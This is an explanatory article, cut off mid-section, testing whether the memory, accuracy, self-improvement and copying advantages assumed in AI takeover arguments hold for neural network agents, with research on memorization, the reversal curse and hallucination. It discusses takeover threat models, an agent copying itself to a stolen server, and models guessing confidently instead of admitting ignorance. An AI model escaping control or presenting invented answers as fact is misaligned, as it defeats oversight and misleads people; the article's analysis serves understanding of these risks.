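# Which assumed machine advantages hold for neural network agents

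## The advantages machines were assumed to have

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on computers, which differ from brains in ways that could matter a great deal in a conflict between machines and people. A stored file does not fade with age, a processor adds numbers without mistakes, and a programmer can rewrite a program or copy it in seconds. Since the 1960s, writers on the future of AI have expected thinking machines to share some or all of these properties. Some have made takeover arguments, which hold that AI systems could gain lasting control over humanity against its will.

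Many of the best-known takeover arguments are older than the AI systems now in use. Today's AI agents are large neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data, whereas older programs followed rules that somebody wrote. A neural network agent is a trained network, usually a language model, that pursues tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Whether such an agent has the advantages assumed in those arguments is a factual question that has to be answered separately for each advantage.

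Takeover arguments depend on premises about what machines can do, as the philosopher John Danaher explained in a 2013 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). His version has three premises: an entity vastly more powerful than humanity, with goals that contradict humanity's, would probably bring doom; any AI of greater than human intelligence would probably be vastly more powerful than humanity; and such an AI's goals would probably contradict humanity's. The second premise is about abilities, and it rests on what Danaher called the Decisive Advantage Thesis. Without that thesis, a hostile machine is about as worrying as a hostile person. The thesis also supports I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines.

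Danaher added the condition that a machine's advantages must be of the right kind. A machine could outdo people at many tasks without any of them helping it to design a better machine or seize power. The most ambitious takeover arguments require a machine to have enough advantages of the right kind to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination.

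### Three lists, 2012 to 2026

The post was a commentary on Sotala's 2012 survey, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, which sorted the supposed advantages into four groups. The hardware advantages are greater speed and greater parallel processing power. A mind that runs 10% faster than a human one gains more than a month of extra thinking every year. The self-improvement advantages are better algorithms, new mental modules for special tasks, and motivation that the machine can edit so that it never needs to be bored or tired. To show how much better algorithms can help, Sotala cited a production-planning benchmark on which performance rose 43-million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

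Sotala's third group, the co-operative advantages, covers copying, perfect co-operation between copies, clearer communication and the transfer of skills between minds. The fourth lists human handicaps, mainly biases in reasoning, that a designed mind might never have.

Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages in his book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces in full. Five concern hardware: the speed of the computing elements, the speed of communication between them, their number, storage capacity, and a last item that combines reliability, lifespan and sensors. The other five concern software: editability, duplicability, goal coordination, memory sharing, and new modules and algorithms. Several of the hardware advantages rest on large ratios between machines and brains. For example,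 a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second.

Five of the ten bear directly on memory, error, self-improvement and copying, and Bostrom's exact claims about them deserve attention.

- Storage: human working memory holds four or five chunks of information, and digital minds could have more. On one estimate an adult brain stores about a billion bits in the long term, less than a cheap smartphone. A machine could store far more and reach it faster.
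- Reliability: transistors are more reliable than neurons, so a digital brain could spend less on redundancy. Processors do not tire after a few hours or decay after a few decades.
- Editability: it is easier to try out changes of parameters in software than in living tissue. The example is a simulated brain to which an experimenter adds neurons in one area.
- Duplicability: software allows any number of accurate copies, made quickly, up to the limit of the available hardware. A human child starts with none of its parents' knowledge.
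- Memory sharing: a billion copies of a program could synchronize their databases and so all know what any one of them learned in the past hour. Bostrom attached a limit: direct transfer needs a standard format for memories, so it would not work between just any two machine minds, and not between first-generation brain simulations.

These claims are more modest than people tend to remember. Bostrom wrote that a digital mind could store more, not that it would remember everything. The reliability claim is about components, and a mind made of reliable components can still reach wrong conclusions. Editability helps an experimenter, who may or may not be the machine itself. The claims seem to have become absolute as people repeated them. As a small example, Danaher, summarizing Sotala, credits AI with better "fidelity of recall", but in the section on memory Sotala suggests only that extra parallel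 power might act like a larger working memory.

The newest list is in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). The paper discusses how AI might go from roughly human-level ability (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) to ability beyond that of large organizations of experts (artificial superintelligence, or ASI). Its table of digital advantages has six entries: input and output speed, internal processing speed, working memory and memorization, independence from any particular computer, lossless replication, and the sharing of experience at high bandwidth. The table does not list reliability or editability.

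| Assumed advantage | Sotala | Bostrom, via AI Impacts | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better memory | Something like a larger working memory | Larger working memory; larger, faster long-term storage | Larger working memory; memorization of large parts of the internet |
| Fewer errors | Freedom from human biases | More reliable components; no fatigue | No entry |
| Self-improvement | Better algorithms, new modules, editable motivation | Editability; new modules and algorithms | No entry |
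| Copying | Copyability | Duplicability | Lossless replication |
| Sharing what copies learn | Transfer of skills | Memory sharing | High-bandwidth sharing of experience |

Genewein and colleagues chose advantages that grow with more computing power, and they may have thought that reliability and editability do not, so the two gaps should not be read as a retraction. They also discuss self-improvement elsewhere in their report, as one of four pathways from AGI to ASI, and consider what might slow it down. Still, the treatment has changed notably since 2012 and 2014, when the ease of altering a digital mind was presented as a property the machine had from the start. By 2026, AI improving AI was presented as a research process with bottlenecks, which might go fast or slowly.

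### The machines the early authors had in mind

Sotala wrote about two kinds of digital mind. One is the upload, or whole brain emulation, which is a human mind copied into software by simulating the brain in detail. The other is an AGI that people design using the principles of computer science. Sotala imagined that its builders could make such an AGI easy to understand and modify, and that it might read its own design documents. In the simplest case, it would find a paper describing a faster version of an algorithm it uses and switch to it.

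For a hand-written program of that sort, the classic advantages are almost automatic. Its facts sit in a database, its processor does the arithmetic, its source code can be inspected, and it can be copied like any other file. An upload could be copied just as well, and an experimenter could modify it. But a faithful simulation of a human brain would presumably forget names and make mistakes in long division as the original did, and it would have no special insight into its own wiring. The lists therefore combined the strengths of two different kinds of machine, and no single machine was ever certain to have them all.

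Sotala noted that copying depends on having enough hardware, and that nearly every other advantage outside the hardware group depends on minds being easy to understand and modify. If general intelligence turned out to be a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, improving a mind could be hard and slow. Sotala also cited Richard Loosemore's worry that the behaviour of a whole mind might not be derivable from the behaviour of its interacting parts. A neural network with billions of adjustable numbers looks much like the case Loosemore worried about.

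Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, had also set out advantages that minds in general might have over evolved ones, and he gave most weight to a machine's ability to improve itself. His chapter, Yudkowsky (2007), describes intelligence as a stack of levels with code at the bottom. In a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2006) said he had written the chapter in 2002 and had since changed many of his opinions.

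The oldest description fits today's agents best. Good, a British mathematician, finished *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1964 and published it in 1965. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that would learn from reward and punishment and need teaching somewhat as a child does. The network would be paired with an ordinary computer, for operations that people know how to formalize, and with a large, rather slow store of information. Good did not assume that the network itself would calculate exactly or hold every fact.

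Good also distinguished retention from recall, which later lists tend to group together as memory. Good estimated that a person can learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and a machine of the early 1960s could already store that many. Recall, which means finding the right item at the right moment, was harder than retention, and the ordinary human brain was far better at it than any computer.

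*Foom & Doom 1*, an essay on sudden AI takeoff, predicts that the dangerous machine will come from a different and more powerful approach than language models, and that this approach might need as little as 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence. If that is right, flaws in current agents are little reassurance, since the later machine need not share them. Its strengths are also uncertain, because nobody can test it yet. People can test neural network agents, which companies are now putting to work.

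### How a neural network agent works

A neural network is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine what the network does. A large language model has billions of weights or more.

The model reads and writes text in tokens, each about the length of a short word. To produce the next token, it turns each token so far into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers, which multiply the numbers by the model's weights and add the results. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Ordinary software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the whole calculation again, so a 500-token answer takes 500 rounds.

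Training is the stage that changes the weights. The network predicts the next token in a piece of text, its predicted probabilities are compared with the actual token, and every weight is adjusted slightly to make that token more probable. After a great many repetitions, the weights encode grammar, facts and ways of solving problems. Later stages of training reward the model for helpful answers or completed tasks. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. It can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or knowledge when a network trains on something new.

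Inference means running the trained model, and it normally leaves the weights unchanged. During inference, the model can use only what is in its weights or its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. That text includes the user's instructions, any documents supplied, and everything the model has written so far in the task. If an agent discovers that a server is down, that information is in its context and is lost when the session ends, unless the agent saved it to a file or somebody trains a model on a record of the session.

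A company can run many copies of one set of weights. Each running copy, called an instance, has its own context. Two instances with the same weights have the same skills and general knowledge, but neither has access to the other's context.

Tools turn a text predictor into an agent. The surrounding software gives the model a list of commands, such as "search the web" or "run this program". When the model writes a command in the agreed format, the software pauses the model, carries out the command, and adds the result to the context. The model then continues writing with the result in view. Agents complete long jobs by repeating this loop. Genewein and colleagues mention one in which AI moved a codebase of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Work like that involves opening files, compiling code and running tests, none of which the network can do by itself.

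The bare network is the trained network alone, and the agent with tools is that network plus the software, files, calculators and checkers it can use. People often make claims about what "AI" can do without specifying which they mean, and the difference is large for memory and arithmetic.

A neural network does not automatically inherit the strengths of the computer it runs on. A disk stores the file of weights perfectly, but the file has no entry for the boiling point of ethanol. If the model has learned that fact, it is spread across very many weights, each of which slightly influences which token comes next. The chip carries out each multiplication reliably, though usually with coarse rounding to save time and memory, but it is computing probabilities for the next token. A network asked to multiply two long numbers without tools will therefore produce digits that its training made likely,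 which may be wrong. A model can hallucinate, or present a false statement as fact, even when every component of the computer works flawlessly.

Self-knowledge is another assumed advantage. Genewein and colleagues write that perhaps the most distinctive trait of AI is that people know its full algorithmic description. This is true of a neural network in the sense that an engineer can print out the code and every weight. But that does not mean the engineer or the model can tell which of the billions of weights to change to make the model better at chemistry.

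### Four premises

With these terms, the assumptions behind many takeover arguments can take the form of four sentences that evidence could show to be false.

1. Perfect recall: an agent can retrieve, correctly and whenever it needs to, anything it met in training or in its later work. This supports the step in which one system commands the knowledge of every human specialist and follows a plan for months or years without losing the thread.
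2. Exact computation: an agent can carry out any well-defined calculation or chain of reasoning, however long, without error. This supports the step in which the system completes a complicated plan and never makes the slip that would let people notice and stop it.
3. Easy self-upgrading: an agent can quickly make itself more capable by changing its own weights or software, without losing abilities it already has. This supports the step from roughly human ability to far greater ability in less time than people need to react.
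4. Cheap copying: an agent can set up further running copies of itself, with all its skills and knowledge, at a small cost compared with the value of their work. This supports the step from a single system to a population large enough to rival humanity.

Different arguments depend on different premises. The economist Robin Hanson, a critic of the idea of a sudden local explosion, describes its usual form as a story in which a single AI system with a small team pulls ahead soon after the system can usefully modify its own mental architecture (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). That story depends almost entirely on the third premise. Several arguments in a collection by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, depend on the fourth. The researcher Richard Ngo argues that duplicating an AI is very easy and would probably cost far less than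 training it did. Holden Karnofsky goes further and does not assume superhuman intelligence, arguing that several hundred million copies of a human-level system might be dangerous through numbers alone.

The third premise is closely related to the idea that an agent could leave its own weights alone and help to design or train a more capable successor. The two are often grouped in takeover arguments as "self-improvement", but their requirements differ. An agent that rewrites itself must work on the network it is running on, and may damage it. Building a successor takes data, chips, experiments and time, much as it does when people build one, and the old model stays intact if the attempt fails.

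Speed appears on all three lists but is not among the four. The early authors were largely right about the speed of later machines. Genewein and colleagues note that current language models can take in several books in seconds. Neural networks also have stamina, because they do not get sleepy. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* lists round-the-clock work first among the strengths of an automated researcher. Neither trait implies much about recall or error, though, because a fast and tireless agent can still make mistakes.

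An agent that falls short of "perfect" or "exact" may still be far better than any person. Each premise therefore has a strict version, that the agent is perfect, and a comparative one, that it is better than people. A takeover argument may require only the comparative version. If an agent forgets one fact in a hundred and a human expert forgets thirty, the strict premise is false, but the agent still has the advantage. Some arguments do require the strict version, such as an argument that an agent could carry out a ten-thousand-step plan that a single slip would expose.

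### Bare network, agent with tools, and cost

Judging an assumed advantage requires asking whether the bare network has it, whether the agent with tools has it, and what resources it takes. A pocket calculator illustrates why these questions need separate answers.

Most people cannot multiply 4,827 by 9,316 in their heads, but anyone with a calculator can get the answer, 44,968,332, in a few seconds. The calculator gives them this ability without improving their mental arithmetic. They still have to notice that the problem calls for a calculator, know which numbers to multiply, and press the right keys, because a calculator will give an exact answer even if they enter the wrong calculation.

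The same goes for a neural network agent that hands its arithmetic to a program, its facts to a database or its proofs to an automatic checker. This can make that part of the task more exact, sometimes completely exact, but the network still chooses what to hand over and interprets the result. So with a tool, the second premise can be true of a calculation but still false of the project it belongs to.

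Each use of a tool takes time and adds tokens to the context. Checking an answer five times takes roughly five times as much computation as checking it once, and a copy needs a chip to run on for as long as it works. An advantage does little to support a takeover argument if using it costs more than the work is worth. Tools also matter for control, because they are separate from the model and an operator can log, restrict or switch them off. An agent that copied itself to a stolen server would bring the abilities in its weights but would have to find or rebuild its tools.

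People also have calculators, databases and search engines, so access to these tools alone gives neither people nor agents an advantage. A comparison between them is unfair if only one side can use tools. Good recalled that the mathematician M. H. A. Newman had suggested as early as 1946 that a mathematician might use an electronic computer as "rough paper".

Genewein and colleagues had difficulty defining superintelligence by comparison with humans, because better technology keeps making humans more capable. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it. They therefore used a fixed human baseline. At a minimum, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. This baseline is workable for measuring intelligence but doesn't suit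 arguments about AI takeover, because humans in that situation would have all the technology available at the time, including other AI systems.

Sharing the same tools does not make people and AI systems equal, however. Genewein and colleagues expect both to gain from faster computers, but AI systems to gain disproportionately. For example, a person searching a database types a query, waits, and reads the answer at a few words a second. An agent can send a thousand queries and take in all the results before the person has finished the first page.

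## Recall of facts learned in training

Perfect recall, the first of the four premises, requires a model to store facts, retrieve them and know which facts it has. A model might store a fact but fail to produce it, as people do with names. It might also lack the fact and answer as confidently as if it knew it. Good's distinction between retention and recall covers the first failure but not the second, which has caused more trouble in practice. Both failures concern recall from the weights. An agent can use notes, files and the context window to look up what its weights lack.

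### How much the weights can hold

Each learned fact is spread over many weights, which also store other facts. Training on the sentence "Anya Forger was born on October 2" makes the model slightly more likely to produce "October" after "Anya Forger was born on", but training on later sentences changes the same weights and partly undoes this. The model still retains facts that come up often, but it may retain almost nothing of a fact that comes up only once.

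Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small language models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Because these details were random, the researchers could calculate how many bits of information they contained, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. A birth date, for example, is one of 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits.

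The models stored about 2 bits per parameter (weight), so a birth date takes up about eight parameters. This figure held across model sizes and designs, but only if each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, it fell to 1 bit. Useless text reduced capacity even more. When the training mix had seven junk tokens for every useful one, and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text cut that loss to a factor of two, apparently because the model learned which text was worth remembering.

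Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure by a different method. They trained models on random strings of tokens, which have no grammar or meaning, so the models could learn to predict them only by memorizing them. GPT-type models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the number of digits used to store each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so precision is not what limits memory. With real text, the models memorized particular passages until they were full, then memorized less and picked up more general patterns instead. A model trained on far more text than it can hold must therefore lose most of the details, and losing them seems to be part of how it learns to generalize.

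The number of bits per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar test on another family of small networks and found only about 0.8.

By these figures, a model with a trillion parameters could hold roughly 250 gigabytes at 2 bits per parameter, or 450 gigabytes at 3.6 bits. Morris and colleagues give the size of one modern training set as 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. (That is under 4 bits per token, which makes sense only if the text is heavily compressed. Uncompressed, it would take up several times more space.) At full capacity, the model could therefore hold around 4% to 6% of the compressed text, or about 1.5% by the lowest of the three estimates. All three estimates come from small models, and the largest that Morris and colleagues used had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying them to a trillion parameters is a large extrapolation.

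This is still far more than a person can remember. Bostrom put an adult's long-term memory at about a billion bits, and the trillion-parameter model would have 2,000 times as much even at 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with only 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters, and 100 passes through the data, to memorize all the facts in Wikidata, the free database that accompanies Wikipedia. A copy of Wikidata fits on an ordinary hard disk. Genewein and colleagues list memorization of large parts of the internet as a digital advantage, and they may well be right if this means the gist of the text, since the weights do not have room for the exact wording.

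### Books that models know by heart

An average of a few percent could mean that a model memorized some documents in full and almost nothing of the rest. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) found something closer to this than to an even spread across documents. Their paper, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books, in more than 3,000 experiments. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some books entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel, which it could reproduce nearly in full, verbatim, given only the opening words.

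Repetition is a likelier explanation for the difference than lack of capacity. A famous novel appears on the web many times in copies and quotations, while an obscure one may appear only once. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 31 gigabytes. A novel takes up less than a megabyte, so all 200 books would have fitted easily.

No human reader of Harry Potter could match this recall. It still needs checking, because a model that recites one book perfectly may recall another only vaguely.

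### Facts that come out only one way round

A person who learns that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can usually answer when asked who directed it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often cannot. They made up celebrities, including Barrington, and fine-tuned models on sentences that always put the name before the description. As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) summarizes the result, a model given the description was then no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

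The way networks learn helps explain why they can fail to recall a fact in reverse. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." raises the probability of the film's title after her name, but that step does not raise the probability of her name after the title. A database can search the same record by either column, while a network would need separate training on the reverse order.

Later work showed that the gap depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, with GLM, which learns by filling in blanks. On one reversed task GLM got about 80% right and Llama got 0%. A modified form of fine-tuning then raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards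 and backwards, keeping names intact, and these models also did much better on reversed questions.

Golovneva and colleagues write that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because a few facts come up constantly and most come up rarely. Famous facts appear in both orders, so a current model should seldom get them wrong. The problem should appear where the training text gave an obscure fact in only one order and nobody corrected for it. It affects only facts recalled from the weights. If the sentence about Barrington is in the context window, a model can easily reverse it.

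### Why models invent facts

A forgotten fact does little harm if the model declines to answer, but models sometimes give a wrong answer instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They proved that a model trained only on true statements can still produce false ones, by linking the task of producing statements to the easier task of sorting them into true and false.

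Suppose a pile of statements is half truths from the training distribution and half plausible falsehoods chosen at random. A language model can sort the pile with no extra training, by accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above some cutoff and rejecting it otherwise. The cutoff is 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods. The theorem then says:

error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

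V is the number of valid statements, and V/E is small for a topic like birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is zero when the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff matches how often such statements occur.

The factor of two arises because falsehoods fill half the pile, so each one makes up 1/(2E) of it. The model wrongly accepts a falsehood only if it assigns that falsehood a probability above 1/E, which means it generates the falsehood at least twice as often as the pile contains it. The model wrongly rejects a truth when it assigns that truth too little probability. If the model is calibrated, most of the missing probability goes to falsehoods.

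Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions of text, further training would make that change. A well-trained base model (one that has only been through pretraining) should therefore make errors wherever it cannot tell truth from falsehood. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. But birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a particular birthday cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones.

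The next step is to estimate how common such facts are, using a method that Alan Turing devised and Good published in 1953. The method uses the share of observations that are one of a kind so far to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. For example, if a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird will belong to a species not yet on the list is about 20%.

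For facts the argument is the same. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The full bound, for facts with no pattern behind them, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, and N is the number of examples. With a billion examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the two middle terms come to about half a percentage point each, so they lower the minimum error rate for a calibrated model from 20% to 19%. For the capitals of countries, s is practically zero, so the bound sets no meaningful minimum, and models rarely get capitals wrong.

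Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved a simpler version, without prompts or the option of saying "I don't know", in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that older bound no longer implies any hallucination once the training corpus is large enough, so that form leaves open whether more data could eliminate hallucination. Another form does not depend on the size of the corpus, but it also assumes, roughly, that no unseen fact is far more probable than the others.

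The theory does not explain every made-up fact. Made-up references are among the best-known hallucinations, yet few titles should appear only once in the training data, because authors repeat the titles of their papers on web pages, in CVs and in reference lists. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work published in *Nature*, suggests that the network itself may be the cause, because it is poor at storing titles that a database would store well.

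Hallucination is still avoidable. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. The theorem does not apply to such a program because it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text. After pretraining, developers could in principle train models to abstain whenever they are unsure, but Kalai and colleagues think that the usual way of scoring models discourages abstaining.

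Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a score. A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers will get about three right and make about 997 false statements, but it will still outscore a model that admits it doesn't know any of them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers choose among models partly by such scores, so models continue to guess.

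Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses three, and "I don't know" scores zero, answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 75% sure. Some school exams have used this kind of scoring for years, but stating the penalty in the question is new. It lets an unsure model guess when there is no penalty and say "I don't know" when there is one.

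### How a model recognizes a familiar name

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some internal signal of whether it knows the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced part of such a mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the model declines to answer by default. When a question named a well-known person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, internal features that respond to familiar names suppressed this default and the model answered. For the invented name Michael Batkin, the default stayed active. When the researchers artificially activated the signal for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

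This suggests how some hallucinations arise in ordinary use. A name can be familiar to the model even when the requested fact is missing. For example, a scientist's name may appear often in the training text, but the titles of their papers only rarely. The familiar name suppresses the refusal, so the model produces an answer without the fact.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) examined how ten smaller open models choose between answering and abstaining. Without intervention, the rate of false commitments (answers where the model should have abstained) ranged from 13% to 43%. Intervening on the circuit lowered the rate in all ten models. At three times the normal strength, the rate fell from 38% to 15% in one Qwen model, but only from 43% to 41% in one Gemma model. At a thousand times the normal strength, most of the models returned to near their original rates. These networks do seem to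 contain something that tracks ignorance, but strengthening it does not reliably prevent false commitments.

### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

How often a model is wrong depends partly on how often it answers. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 short factual questions of a test called SimpleQA. They then had the models answer each question twice, compare the two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. With this check, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of all questions to 14%, and its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. The more trustworthy version therefore scores lower under the usual scoring, which counts only right answers.

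The table shows results for three of those models and two newer ones. The share of wrong answers was calculated from the published scores by subtraction. The three tests have different questions, so rows from different tests are not comparable.

| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained or incomplete | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SimpleQA | 49% | 44% | 7% | Kalai and colleagues |
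| GPT-5, two-answer check | SimpleQA | 42% | 14% | 44% | Kalai and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SimpleQA | 71% | 28% | 1% | Kalai and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro, two-answer check | SimpleQA | 61% | 9% | 30% | Kalai and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SimpleQA | 37% | 30% | 33% | Kalai and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two-answer check | SimpleQA | 34% | 20% | 46% | Kalai and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100Q-Hard | 60% | 27% | 13% | *Honesty & Hallucinations* |
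| Claude Fable 5.2 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | Artificial Analysis |

The Mythos Preview figures come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, notes on Anthropic's own report about the model. 100Q-Hard is an internal Anthropic test of difficult questions, which the model had to answer without web search or other tools.

The newest figures are in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, even the best models scored slightly above zero, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led with 67, even though the revised version left out questions that had become too easy.

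Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, defined as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right. Claude Fable 5.2 fails to answer about 21% of the questions correctly and gives a wrong answer to about 12%, so its hallucination rate is more than half. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have a rate of only 4%. They are much better at declining to answer when they can't recall a fact, although Fable 5.2 recalls more facts. Even a model that recalls very little can evidently be good at declining. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, and MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on an earlier 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, at 1%.

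A newer model can be less cautious than its predecessor. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without search. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error.

Web search reduces hallucinations. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) cites OpenAI's average hallucination rate of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and reports a lower rate with browsing on. The news site Aigazine reports that 5.8% of the model's responses had at least one major error, which is probably the figure with browsing. If so, search roughly halved the share of faulty responses. Kalai and colleagues expected search to leave some errors, because a model trained to guess will still guess when search finds nothing useful.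 Search also does not prevent miscalculations.

Companies' own figures for hallucination rates deserve some caution. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's hallucination rate had changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates, and later changed the metric again. Both sets of figures show a large improvement from Sol to Astra, but the rates evidently depend a good deal on the method of measurement.

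### Compared with a person and with a database

A large model has far broader factual knowledge than any single person, even allowing for its hallucinations. It is hard to imagine a person answering four in five difficult questions across law, medicine, engineering and the humanities from memory. The comparative version of the first premise therefore holds for general knowledge, and a takeover argument that requires only a machine with very broad knowledge can rely on this version.

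The strict version of this assumption, that a network recalls facts as reliably as a database, is false. A working database returns the record it holds, whichever column the user searches by, and reports when there is no record. A network on its own retains a small fraction of what it read, may recall a fact only if the question is put in the right order, and sometimes invents an answer that looks just like a recalled fact. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, but that their accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Perfect abstention would stop a model from inventing answers, but it would not supply the missing facts.

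Which facts models recall unreliably matters a lot for takeover arguments. Models are most reliable on subjects many people have written about, such as organic chemistry or Python, and least reliable on facts that appear in the training data once or not at all. A plan against particular people or institutions would depend on many of these rare or missing facts, such as who holds the key to a server room or which supplier a laboratory switched to last month. No training set contains most of them, so an agent would have to find them out while carrying out the plan and keep track of them for as long as it lasted.

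## Memory during a task and learning from experience

An agent that finds out who holds the key to a server room can keep that fact in its context, in a file or, if someone trains the model further, in its weights. These three kinds of memory fail in different ways, so the assumption of perfect recall needs to be checked separately for each.

### How a model reads its context

Attention is the calculation that lets a model use earlier tokens. In each layer, the model turns every token into three lists of numbers: a key, a value and a query. The key works like the label on a folder, the value like its contents, and the query like a description of what the current token needs. The model compares the current query with the key of every token so far, and a closer match gets a higher score. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions:

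share of token i = e^(score of i) / (e^(score of 1) + e^(score of 2) + … + e^(score of n))

Nothing in the context fades with time. The first token's key and value are unchanged when the model writes token 900,000. But because attention shares always add up to 1, every extra token takes some attention from the others. Suppose one token holds the answer and scores 10 points higher than all the others. It gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 other tokens, but only 2% among a million. This example is simplified, since a real model runs many such calculations in parallel and can learn sharper matches. A lead of 17 points, for instance, would bring the share among a million back to 96%. Still, the example shows why a longer text is harder to use even when all of it fits in the context.

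Memory use grows with the length of the text because the model has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache. An 80-layer model that stores 1,024 two-byte numbers for each key and each value needs about a third of a megabyte per token. A million tokens therefore take up about 330 gigabytes, while the text itself is only about four megabytes. Agents use the cache heavily because they mostly reread text they have already seen, as Downing (2026) reported in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*.

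### Finding a phrase and combining facts

The advertised size of a context window is only a limit on input length. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that retrieval and reasoning can fail at different lengths, and neither length has to match the advertised limit.

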